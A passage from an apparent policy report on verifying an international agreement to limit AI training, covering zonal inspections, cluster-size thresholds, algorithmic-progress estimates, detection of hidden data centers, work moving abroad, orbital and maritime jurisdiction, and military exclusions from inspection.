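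An agreement would also have to define what makes zones equal. Zones of equal area are easy to draw, but this means little when most of a country's data centers are around a few cities. Zones with equal numbers of chips may be impossible, because a single campus with 400,000 of the 2 million would already hold twice a zone's share. The American outline offers a partial answer, since it would have let inspectors visit arms factories wherever they were. An AI agreement could likewise take the large declared data centers out of the zones and inspect all of them, using zones only to search for undeclared ones. Zones would then be equal if they offered similar opportunities to hide a cluster, and spare electricity supply would indicate that better than area.

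### What would carry over to AI

AI proposals already include sampling. Under Belfield's, auditors might check randomly chosen chips or racks inside a declared data center. Sampling zones of a country, as the plans of the 1960s did, requires some extrapolation because those plans dealt with missiles and troops. It works much better for verifying chips than for verifying what the chips compute.

A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 10,000 of the chips weigh around 160 tons, which a small convoy could carry. But disconnecting and packing 1,250 servers and finding another building with enough power and cooling is slow, while a mobile missile launcher can drive away as soon as the order comes. Halting truck traffic for a few hours and then running checks at the boundary would therefore probably catch a larger share of a big cluster than of a missile force.

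The Inspection Study Group had more confidence in finding fixed launch sites than in counting missiles, so it suggested inspecting the launch sites as well. An AI verification regime could likewise count data halls along with chips. If an operator had trucked its servers away, the transformers, cooling plant and empty racks would remain, and the government would have to explain them.

The group also favored looking first at critical components, the items or people essential to producing the thing under inspection. Inspectors searching for hidden clusters might begin with every building with a large power connection. But the group insisted that the treaty should leave this choice to the inspectors and never restrict them to such components, because a government could always find a way around the limit. If the treaty let them enter only buildings with their own high-voltage line, a builder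 could put its chips in a steelworks that shared one.

Computations are much harder to keep in a zone. Developers regularly save a training run so they can resume it later on the same machines or others. For a model with a trillion parameters, the saved files might take up 16 terabytes, and a line carrying 100 gigabits a second could send them to another zone in about 21 minutes. An operator could move an illegal run out of the zone within half an hour of the announcement, and the inspectors would find chips doing permitted work. Halting network traffic to prevent this, as the 1962 planners would have halted trucks, could cut off hospitals and banks across a tenth of the country.

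The parties could instead require operators in every zone to regularly submit cryptographic commitments to their records, like those proposed for the neutral data center. After the other side chose a zone, operators there would have to produce the matching files, which they couldn't do if they had wiped their machines. This would cover only computers with trusted equipment for making the commitments. An undeclared cluster would have submitted none, but inspectors there would only need to find the chips.

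Zones would also protect less secret information than they would have in 1962. Wiesner thought much of Soviet military security came from guarding the location and size of important targets, and a zonal scheme would have disclosed these a little at a time. Large data centers are difficult to hide anyway, and their owners most want to protect what is inside them. A company with all its data centers in the chosen zone would have to open them to inspectors while a competitor elsewhere in the country did not, so companies would have good reason to lobby over how the zones are drawn.

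The American outline tied the opening of zones to disarmament, so a country would become fully open only when it had few weapons left to protect. An AI agreement without planned reductions would need another schedule. It might open more zones as limits on training became stricter, or close old zones as it opened new ones, which would weaken detection as described above.

It would also need a procedure for urgent leads. If satellites showed new cooling equipment in a closed zone just after the yearly choice, inspectors might otherwise have to wait twelve months. In the same issue of Daedalus, Sohn suggested that inspectors should be allowed to exceed their agreed quota if they convinced an international tribunal that they had reasonable cause for suspicion. The suspected government could argue its case there, but it would not have the veto that MIRI's draft gives to Washington and Beijing.

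## How small a cluster the boundary has to include

A zonal scheme, a declared list and a rule about companies all need a minimum cluster size, because inspectors cannot visit every computer. MIRI's draft covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, while Baker and colleagues would cover only thousands of chips running for months. A lower limit brings more buildings, owners and countries inside the boundary.

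### From a limit on training to a limit on clusters

Suppose governments want to stop secret training runs of *C* operations and expect to uncover any hidden project within *T* seconds. The largest cluster they can leave uninspected, in H100-equivalents, is then

*n* = *C* / (989 × 10¹² × *u* × *T*)

where *u* is the share of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice. Scher and colleagues use 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic. If *T* is one year, governments that want to stop runs of 10²⁴ FLOP can ignore clusters of up to 64 H100-equivalents. For 10²⁵ FLOP the figure is about 640, and for 10²⁶ it is about 6,400. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs so far at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Much of the disagreement over cluster size is therefore a disagreement about which training runs are dangerous.

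The formula assumes the whole run takes place in one cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several small or medium-sized sites could carry out a large run together, so the limit has to be well below *n*.

MIRI's sixteen H100-equivalents perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at their rated speed. At half that speed, they need about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts requiring approval, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, above which it prohibits training. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full. Either way, a prohibited training run on a cluster just small enough to escape inspection would take years.

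The limit gives less protection against changes to existing models. The draft prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates the agreement. Sixteen H100s could do that much in about five months, or ten weeks with 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

The narrower proposal leaves room for much larger training runs. If "thousands of chips" means 5,000, a cluster of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. That is twenty times the most MIRI would allow, though only about a fifth of the compute used in the largest runs so far.

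The two limits also differ in how easily outsiders could detect a cluster. An H100 draws 700 watts, so sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Five thousand need 3.5 megawatts, and the rest of the server hardware and cooling could double that. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect that those of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

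### How many clusters each limit would cover

No complete public count of AI clusters by size seems to exist. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on individual machines and estimated that in March 2025 the United States had around 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China around 15 percent. But their data are incomplete. China's share appeared to double between 2019 and 2022, and they could not tell whether this had really happened or they had missed machines.

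For a rough estimate, suppose that 100 clusters in the world have at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that the count rises fivefold each time the minimum size falls tenfold. The starting number is a guess, and if the true figure is 300, every count below triples. The fivefold rise has somewhat more support. If the count rose tenfold instead, clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips would together hold as much computing capacity as clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. That would conflict with *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which finds that the vast majority of AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centers.

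| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Cost of the chips | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Clusters at least this large (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 70 MW | 6 hours | 20 |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 7 MW | 2.3 days | 100 |
| 5,000 | $160 million | 3.5 MW | 4.7 days | 160 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 700 kW | 23 days | 500 |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 70 kW | 8 months | 2,500 |
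| 16 | $500,000 | 11 kW | 4 years | 9,000 |

The costs for the other sizes are extrapolated from MIRI's 2025 price for sixteen H100s. The number of clusters with 16 or more chips is the least certain count. It would be about 2,200 if the number of clusters rose threefold with each tenfold decrease in size, and more than 60,000 if it rose tenfold.

The cost column gives some idea of who would be on the list. Few organizations other than cloud companies, AI developers and governments can spend $160 million on chips, and most clusters of that size are probably in the United States and China, given those countries' shares of computing. Universities, hospitals and medium-sized firms in most of the world can afford to spend half a million dollars.

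The IAEA carries out a little over two verification activities per facility each year. At that rate, 160 clusters would need about 370 visits a year, while 9,000 would need about 21,000, or seven times the IAEA's current total. Moving small clusters into shared buildings, as MIRI proposes, would reduce the number of visits but require thousands of owners to move their chips.

### How quickly the limit falls

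Better training methods and data keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach the same capability. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of *r* each year, *C* in the formula falls by the same factor, and so does the largest cluster that governments can ignore. After *t* years, a limit that began at *n*₀ has to fall to *n*₀/*r*ᵗ to give the same protection.

The threefold yearly fall in required compute used in MIRI's draft comes from a study of models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about 5 after one year, below 2 after two, and 0.6 after three. Scher and colleagues accept that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those machines, and they think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore restricts AI research so that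 the limit would not have to fall as fast. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months. He also considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a better method.

Estimates published since late 2025 mostly suggest a faster fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, and measured how steeply the line fell. The median fall across levels was sixteenfold per year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. It forecast a twentyfold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent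 interval from 2 to 200.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but called the method "quite unreliable". The International AI Safety Report gives a range of twofold to sixfold, from a 2024 study, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

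The table applies these rates to a limit of 5,000 H100-equivalents, which would begin with about 160 clusters on the list.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Who gives the figure | Limit after three years | Clusters on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 625 | 700 |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 185 | 1,600 |
| 6× | *From AGI to ASI* | 23 | 7,000 |
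| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 5 | 20,000 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | about 1 | nearly every AI chip |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 0.02 | many ordinary computers too |

At the slowest rate, an agency about half the size of the IAEA could probably keep up. At a rate of ten times a year, the narrow proposal's limit would have to fall to MIRI's limit of sixteen chips in about two and a half years.

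The counts assume that the world's stock of chips stays the same, but a fixed limit would cover more owners as chips get cheaper. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold each year. At that rate, the sixteen H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $150,000 in 2028, and many more people could afford enough chips to exceed the limit.

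### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates vary so much because there is little data. Epoch AI says that companies often keep their training computation secret and that benchmarks stop being useful once models master them, so analysts may fit a line to only a handful of models. Some of those lines give absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Developers can also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. More complex statistical models depend on doubtful assumptions, such as every company having equally good methods at any given time.

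There is also evidence that small clusters benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the improvements in a small modern language model with older techniques and measured how much more computation it then needed. The improvements tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the paper estimates that others in the literature add less than another tenfold. At small scales, then, efficiency rose less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5 times a year. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain.

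They attribute most of the difference to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. In their experiments, it needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress has favored large scales, and describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until its user has enough computing power. If future progress follows this pattern, a secret project confined to a few hundred chips would gain little from discoveries that help only in huge training runs, and a limit on cluster size would stay effective for longer.

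However, their experiments went no higher than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval. A small training run in these experiments uses far less compute than sixteen H100s can supply in two weeks. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply a yearly gain of about 2.2 times at 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range an agreement would police. At that rate, a limit of 5,000 would have to fall to about 450 in three years, but the calculation extends the trend across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also mostly leave out better training data and the further training that developers give a finished model. Epoch AI thinks better data explains a good deal of recent progress, and a small project can benefit from it too.

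Negotiators would be unwise to assume that the cluster size needed to train a model of a given capability will fall by less than a factor of two or three each year, and a factor of ten is quite possible. An agreement that kept the same cluster-size threshold for a decade would almost certainly stop blocking the models it was meant to prevent.

### When the limit does not have to fall

All of this assumes the danger lies at a fixed level of capability. That is true of the superintelligence MIRI fears, and of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, which is no less dangerous when better models exist. But two rivals that allow each other to continue AI development may care mainly about how far a hidden project could get ahead. The declared data centers would benefit from the same discoveries as the hidden project, and would benefit more if Gundlach and colleagues are right.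 The International AI Safety Report also finds that the computation behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would therefore fall further behind the frontier each year, and the two governments could keep their limit unchanged or even raise it.

A halt takes this advantage away, because the declared frontier stops moving while chips keep accumulating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two powers that pause frontier development while their computing capacity doubles every six months. At the start, the weaker power would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years, it would need less than six.

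Lowering the limit also works only while dangerous models take many chips to train. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If someone trained a model that could do catastrophic harm and copies spread, the boundary would have to include every small cluster able to run it. He sees this as a reason to set limits early, while the inspection list can still be fairly short.

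### Harmless owners and aging limits

A low limit would mostly affect people who pose no danger. In the rough count above, about 8,800 of the 9,000 clusters with 16 or more chips have fewer than 5,000. Most of their owners presumably do ordinary research or business, but MIRI's draft would require monitoring all of these clusters. Even Barnett, who favors strict controls, says that smaller limits make tracking harder and more intrusive.

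Whether governments join could also depend on the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, both powers have reason to keep a voluntary pause for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it leaves them with no reason to start. Gan assumed the countries' payoffs, and the model does not include cluster size, so these figures can't be used to determine how long an inspection list can be. But they illustrate how a list that makes cheating harder could also make the agreement too expensive to keep.

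An agreement could separate registration from inspection. Owners of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents would report their size and address, while inspectors would routinely visit only those above 5,000. The inspection threshold would drop on a set date each year unless the parties agreed to keep it unchanged, and inspectors could already find the newly covered clusters in the register. A hospital with three servers would have to register, but inspectors probably would not visit it for years. However, registration would not reveal what a small cluster was computing, so it would not satisfy governments that think a few hundred chips are already enough to do serious harm.

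## Whether sites outside the boundary can be found, and whether work moves there

A register contains only the clusters that owners report. A government that wants to break the agreement will leave its cluster off the register or put it in a country that never joined. A boundary around large declared sites is therefore safe only if other governments notice big clusters outside it and most of the restricted work stays inside it.

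### What satellites and power records can find

The best public evidence on finding data centers comes from Epoch AI, which keeps an open database of large AI sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers start from news, company announcements and older databases, then check satellite images for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. Together, these features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. When the researchers knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the images for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.

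*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that Epoch AI's database began with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The most detailed public map thus leaves out about half of the total. Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden, since the database favors American sites, the largest sites, and those that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI also widened its search over time, so the rise from 15 to 46 percent does not show that detection improved threefold. Nearly all the owners of the listed sites had announced their plans or applied for permits, which a government building in secret would not do.

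Epoch can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and it expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 percent of the time. If a government declared 100,000 chips, an error of that size could put the satellite estimate anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000. The images could show that a big data center existed, but not that its owner had left a quarter of the chips off the declaration. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

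Satellite images are better for checking whether a company has built what it announced than for finding unknown sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, and found that announcements did not always match the visible activity. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Covering all of China once would cost over $140 million even at the lowest price, so researchers who buy images need a clue about where to look. A government with its own satellites can search far more widely.

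Smaller sites are much harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may fail below that. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building, while a 1-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible from above | Data centers of any kind at least this large |
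|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Distinctive cooling equipment | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Equipment common on ordinary buildings | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller sites. Still, if "thousands of chips" in the narrow proposal from Baker and colleagues means 5,000, the agreement would cover clusters that satellites might well miss.

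Electricity records could help find data centers, which draw a steady load day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 of those mines, some of up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would have to visit many sites to learn what the power was for. An agency that carried out 3,000 verification activities a year, as the IAEA does, could visit each of 1,325 large data centers once in under six months, but visiting 30,000 would take it ten years.

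Inspectors could not make these visits outside the boundary. Satellites need no permission, but aircraft need access to airspace, and power records normally come from local utilities. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive, but a country that had refused to join would have little reason to share it.

### Counting chips and listening to staff

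Investigators can also trace chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, and letting international inspectors check samples of them. Public researchers have less data. Epoch built its database of chip sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

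Koopmanschap and Barten use a later Epoch total of 20.2 million chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

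The bound depends on an accurate estimate of total production. If Epoch had underestimated production by 5 percent, another million chips would exist that nobody had tried to trace. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, since a large cloud company could have put it in any of dozens of buildings. An agreement that gave inspectors the manufacturers' serial numbers would help with both problems, at least for chips made after it took effect.

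Staff may know about sites that outsiders cannot detect. Wasil and colleagues describe the American program for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received a total of $83 million after a $415 million settlement. Similar rewards might persuade an engineer to report a hidden cluster, but someone working on a dictatorship's secret project would risk prison or worse, without the protection that American courts gave the Merrill Lynch informants.

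Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence are. A whistleblower program depends on how many people are involved in the violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught. Baker and colleagues' plan uses satellite images only as a supplement.

### Estimates of what could stay hidden

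Researchers have guessed, but not measured, how well a government could hide sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives more precise figures for Plan A, its scenario in which the United States and China bring nearly all AI chips under joint supervision. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's analysis that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This range is an 80 percent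 interval and assumes that both governments act competently. The post itself says that team members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

For a stock of 20.2 million H100s, the range is about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. At 40 percent of rated speed, the smaller number would take almost five months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the larger about ten days. So even a specialist group's best guess doesn't settle whether a hidden project would trail the frontier or could match the largest runs so far. *Introducing Plan A* reports a calculation that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That result depends on guesses about how fast a small, isolated project could improve its methods.

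The United States might have good reason to suspect a site long before it had "unambiguous evidence," and a right to request challenge inspections would let it check. If the regime had a declared list of sites but no such right, the United States would have to choose between ignoring its suspicion and making a public accusation.

How quickly investigators would find a hidden site is even less certain, and no public trial seems to have tested it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If investigators had a 5 percent chance each month of finding a hidden site, they would have a 71 percent chance of finding it during two years of construction, before the chips are switched on, but only a 14 percent chance during a three-month training run.

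Observers can see a building without knowing its purpose. American officials said in 2008 that Syria had begun building a nuclear reactor near Al Kibar in 2001, but they became confident that it was a reactor only in 2007, after obtaining photographs taken inside. Taking six years to identify a site would be far too long for an AI agreement.

### Where Chinese companies found chips abroad

American chip controls are the closest existing test of whether restricting AI work in one place moves it elsewhere. Since October 2022 they have limited which chips companies can buy for use in China, and a good deal of Chinese AI training has moved to other countries.

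The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the rules tightened. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists reliance on foreign cloud computing as one result of China's weakness in chip manufacturing. The committee wants tougher controls and has a reason to stress the problem, but the press reports support it on this point.

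DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, is now the fifth-largest known AI data center in the world by power, at 473 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. DayOne began as the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS. This is consistent with work moving abroad but does not establish how much of the site serves Chinese customers. Johor also attracts operators because it has land and power close to Singapore, which has little of either.

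Chips shipped to Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China are hard to count because customs records do not usually identify a buyer's ultimate parent. One industry source put these shipments at hundreds of thousands of chips in 2025 and 2026. Because the figure comes from a single source, it is useful mainly as a sign that the trade may have been large.

Estimates of smuggling are also imprecise. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors have established much less. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 H100s at the price MIRI uses. Court cases include only the smuggling that investigators detect and can prove, so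 the true figure is surely higher, but we can't tell from these cases how much higher.

The chip rentals may be the most relevant of these cases, because for years they were mostly legal and companies had little need to hide them. Companies moved large amounts of work abroad within a few years of losing access to chips at home.

### Why inspections would push less work abroad

An export ban is an imperfect guide to how companies would respond to an inspection regime, because it gives them a much stronger reason to move. Companies can admit inspectors and keep their chips where they are, but if they cannot buy chips at home, they have to go abroad or do without them.

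Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, or about $175 million a year. If inspections waste 1 percent of that time, the developer loses $1.75 million a year, and avoiding that loss would hardly cover the cost of moving its work to another country. Fear of losing trade secrets could give companies a stronger reason to move, but many would probably still stay.

Governments would also have different incentives under a treaty. China had no reason to stop its companies from renting chips in Malaysia, because the restriction was American and the work helped Chinese industry. By signing a treaty, China would promise to prevent such evasion, and its officials can put far more pressure on a Chinese company than the US Commerce Department can.

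But these reasons apply mainly to permitted work. For a developer set on a training run that the agreement forbids, the treaty is as strict as any export ban, and escaping it could be worth almost any expense or difficulty. An inspection regime might therefore displace far less computing in total than American export controls have, while the few projects that governments most wanted to stop still moved outside the boundary. Negotiators can't estimate how many such projects there would be from the number of chips that moved because of the American controls.

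### Countries that do not join

The largest pool of computing outside a US-China agreement would be operating openly in other countries. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the US and China had about 90 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. If that share still holds, other countries have around 2 million of the 20.2 million chips, twice as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think might stay unaccounted for. A US-China agreement could therefore miss more computing by leaving out other countries than by failing to find secret data centers.

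*Introducing Plan A* treats other countries' participation as a courtesy, arguing that "no other country really has the ability to do much with AI". Nusajaya is a reason to doubt this. If it holds as many chips per megawatt as the four larger sites on Epoch's list, all of them American, it has room for 370,000 to 585,000 H100-equivalents. Even 370,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days at 40 percent of their rated speed.

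A useful refuge needs developers who know how to train a frontier model as well as chips, and most of those developers work for American or Chinese companies. If both the United States and China forbid their companies to do restricted work abroad, as the company-based rules described earlier would allow, a non-party state has to recruit people willing to defy their own governments. The refuge becomes much more dangerous if either country quietly encourages work to move there.

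Cutting these countries off from new chips, as MIRI proposes, would leave them with the chips they already have. Companies would also have plenty of warning, since negotiations could last for years. The AI Futures estimate assumes that diversion would begin only one year before the agreement. To discourage a rush, the parties could announce an early cutoff date and require their companies to account for every large cluster acquired after it, wherever it was.

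Satellites and sales records would still reveal most large sites in these countries. The parties would know that a cluster existed and roughly how big it was, but would have no right to find out what it was training. They would have to persuade the host country to allow a visit, using the mix of chip supplies and pressure that the United States has tried in the Gulf.

### Data centers in orbit and at sea

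An agreement that covered only national territory would miss orbit and the high seas even if every country joined, because they belong to no country.

Computing in orbit began on a very small scale. In May 2025 China launched the first 12 satellites of a planned computing constellation, with a combined speed equal to at most about five H100s. That November the American startup Starcloud put a single H100 into orbit, and Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. But in January 2026 SpaceX, whose AI business owns the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centers.

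A large data center in orbit would be hard to hide. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts, which would take roughly 30,000 square meters of solar panels, and governments already track far smaller objects in orbit. Finding out how many chips it carried, or what they were computing, would be harder.

Space law is fairly clear about which state would be responsible for computing satellites. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and must authorize and supervise them. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. If a Brazilian company paid SpaceX to launch a computing satellite from Florida, both Brazil and the United States would count as launching states, and they would have to agree on which one registered it. The registering state must tell the United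 Nations the satellite's orbit and general function, but need not list its processors.

The treaty also gives states a reciprocal right to visit one another's stations on the Moon, but no equivalent right for satellites. An AI agreement would do better to have inspectors count the chips before launch, when they can still reach them.

The law of the sea gives less consistent answers, because they depend on a data center's location and type of structure. A coastal state has sovereignty over waters up to 12 nautical miles from its shore. Out to 200 nautical miles, it has the exclusive right to authorize installations built for economic purposes. A ship is generally under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. If an American company moored a floating data center 100 miles off Malaysia under a Liberian flag, Malaysia could call it an installation while Liberia called it a ship. The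 agreement would have to settle this in advance.

On the high seas, a ship's flag state has almost exclusive authority over it, and foreign officials cannot normally board without that state's consent. Shipowners choose their flags with regulation in mind. Nearly half of the world's merchant tonnage sails under the flags of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, much of it owned elsewhere. A flag state with light regulation could attract floating data centers in the same way.

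Companies have already put small data centers underwater. Microsoft tested one off Scotland's Orkney Islands, and a Chinese company operates one off Hainan, but both sites are in coastal waters, where jurisdiction is clear. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a hidden undersea site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be technically feasible only under demanding conditions, and that outsiders would be more likely to notice it during construction than afterwards.

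The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has wording that would cover both orbit and the sea. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, at any place under a party's "jurisdiction or control". An AI agreement could use the same phrase, so that each party would have to declare its companies' satellites and ships along with its buildings.

Boarding would need separate consent, but that also has a precedent. In 2004 Liberia and Panama agreed to let the United States board ships flying their flags if it suspected them of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. Under the Liberian agreement, the boarding can go ahead if Liberia does not answer a request within two hours.

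## Military sites and the perimeter of a single inspection

A government gives up far more by opening its military sites to inspectors than Liberia and Panama did by letting American officers board merchant ships, so an AI agreement has to say what happens when a state keeps a site closed. According to *On-Site Inspections*, a research paper from the Arms Control Association in Washington, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev compared inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. He expected the cat to take the bacon as soon as the room was empty. An inspector counting AI chips could likewise learn which companies serve the defense ministry and how busy its computers are.

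### What the United States and India kept closed

One solution is to let each state decide what to exclude from inspection. The NPT does not oblige the United States to accept IAEA inspections, but since 1967 American governments have offered to open their nuclear facilities, except those they exclude for national security reasons. They wanted to show countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. When the United States signed an Additional Protocol in 1998, it kept a national-security exclusion. Powell explained to the president in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) that the United States can keep the IAEA away from any activity of "direct national security significance" and from any related location or information. The United States alone decides what qualifies, and it can apply the exclusion to activities at sites in its civil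 nuclear program.

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, officials may not declare current or former Defense or Energy Department sites of direct national security significance, and the IAEA may not inspect them. Under *National security exclusion*, a section of American defense procurement guidance, a contractor that has to report an activity to the IAEA can notify its program manager at the Defense Department, who then carries out a security assessment covering past and present work. If an AI agreement copied this procedure, a cloud company with a defense contract would have to ask the military whether it could declare a data hall, and the military official would have little reason to approve the request.

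India divided its nuclear program by facility as part of a civil nuclear trade deal with the United States. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2006) offered to open 14 of the country's 22 thermal power reactors to inspection by 2014. This would raise the inspected share of its thermal capacity from 19 to 65 percent. The other eight reactors stayed closed to inspection, along with two fast breeder reactors at Kalpakkam. India called the sorting "solely an Indian determination" and kept the sole right to classify future reactors. It also excluded any facility in a larger strategic hub, even if that facility did no strategic work.

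The 65 percent figure is a poor measure of how much the closed facilities mattered. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that American nonproliferation experts judged such plans by the types of facility they covered as well as the number, because some facilities pose a greater threat. A breeder reactor can produce more plutonium than it consumes, so leaving out two breeders could matter more than leaving out several ordinary reactors. Ten years later, Robertson and Carlson found in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* that the plan had produced an inspected civilian group, an uninspected civilian group and a military group. Some civilian facilities could still add to India's uninspected stock of weapons-usable material. A government could do something similar with AI chips by allowing inspection of 65 percent of them, spread across many small clusters,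 and keeping the rest in one large, closed cluster.

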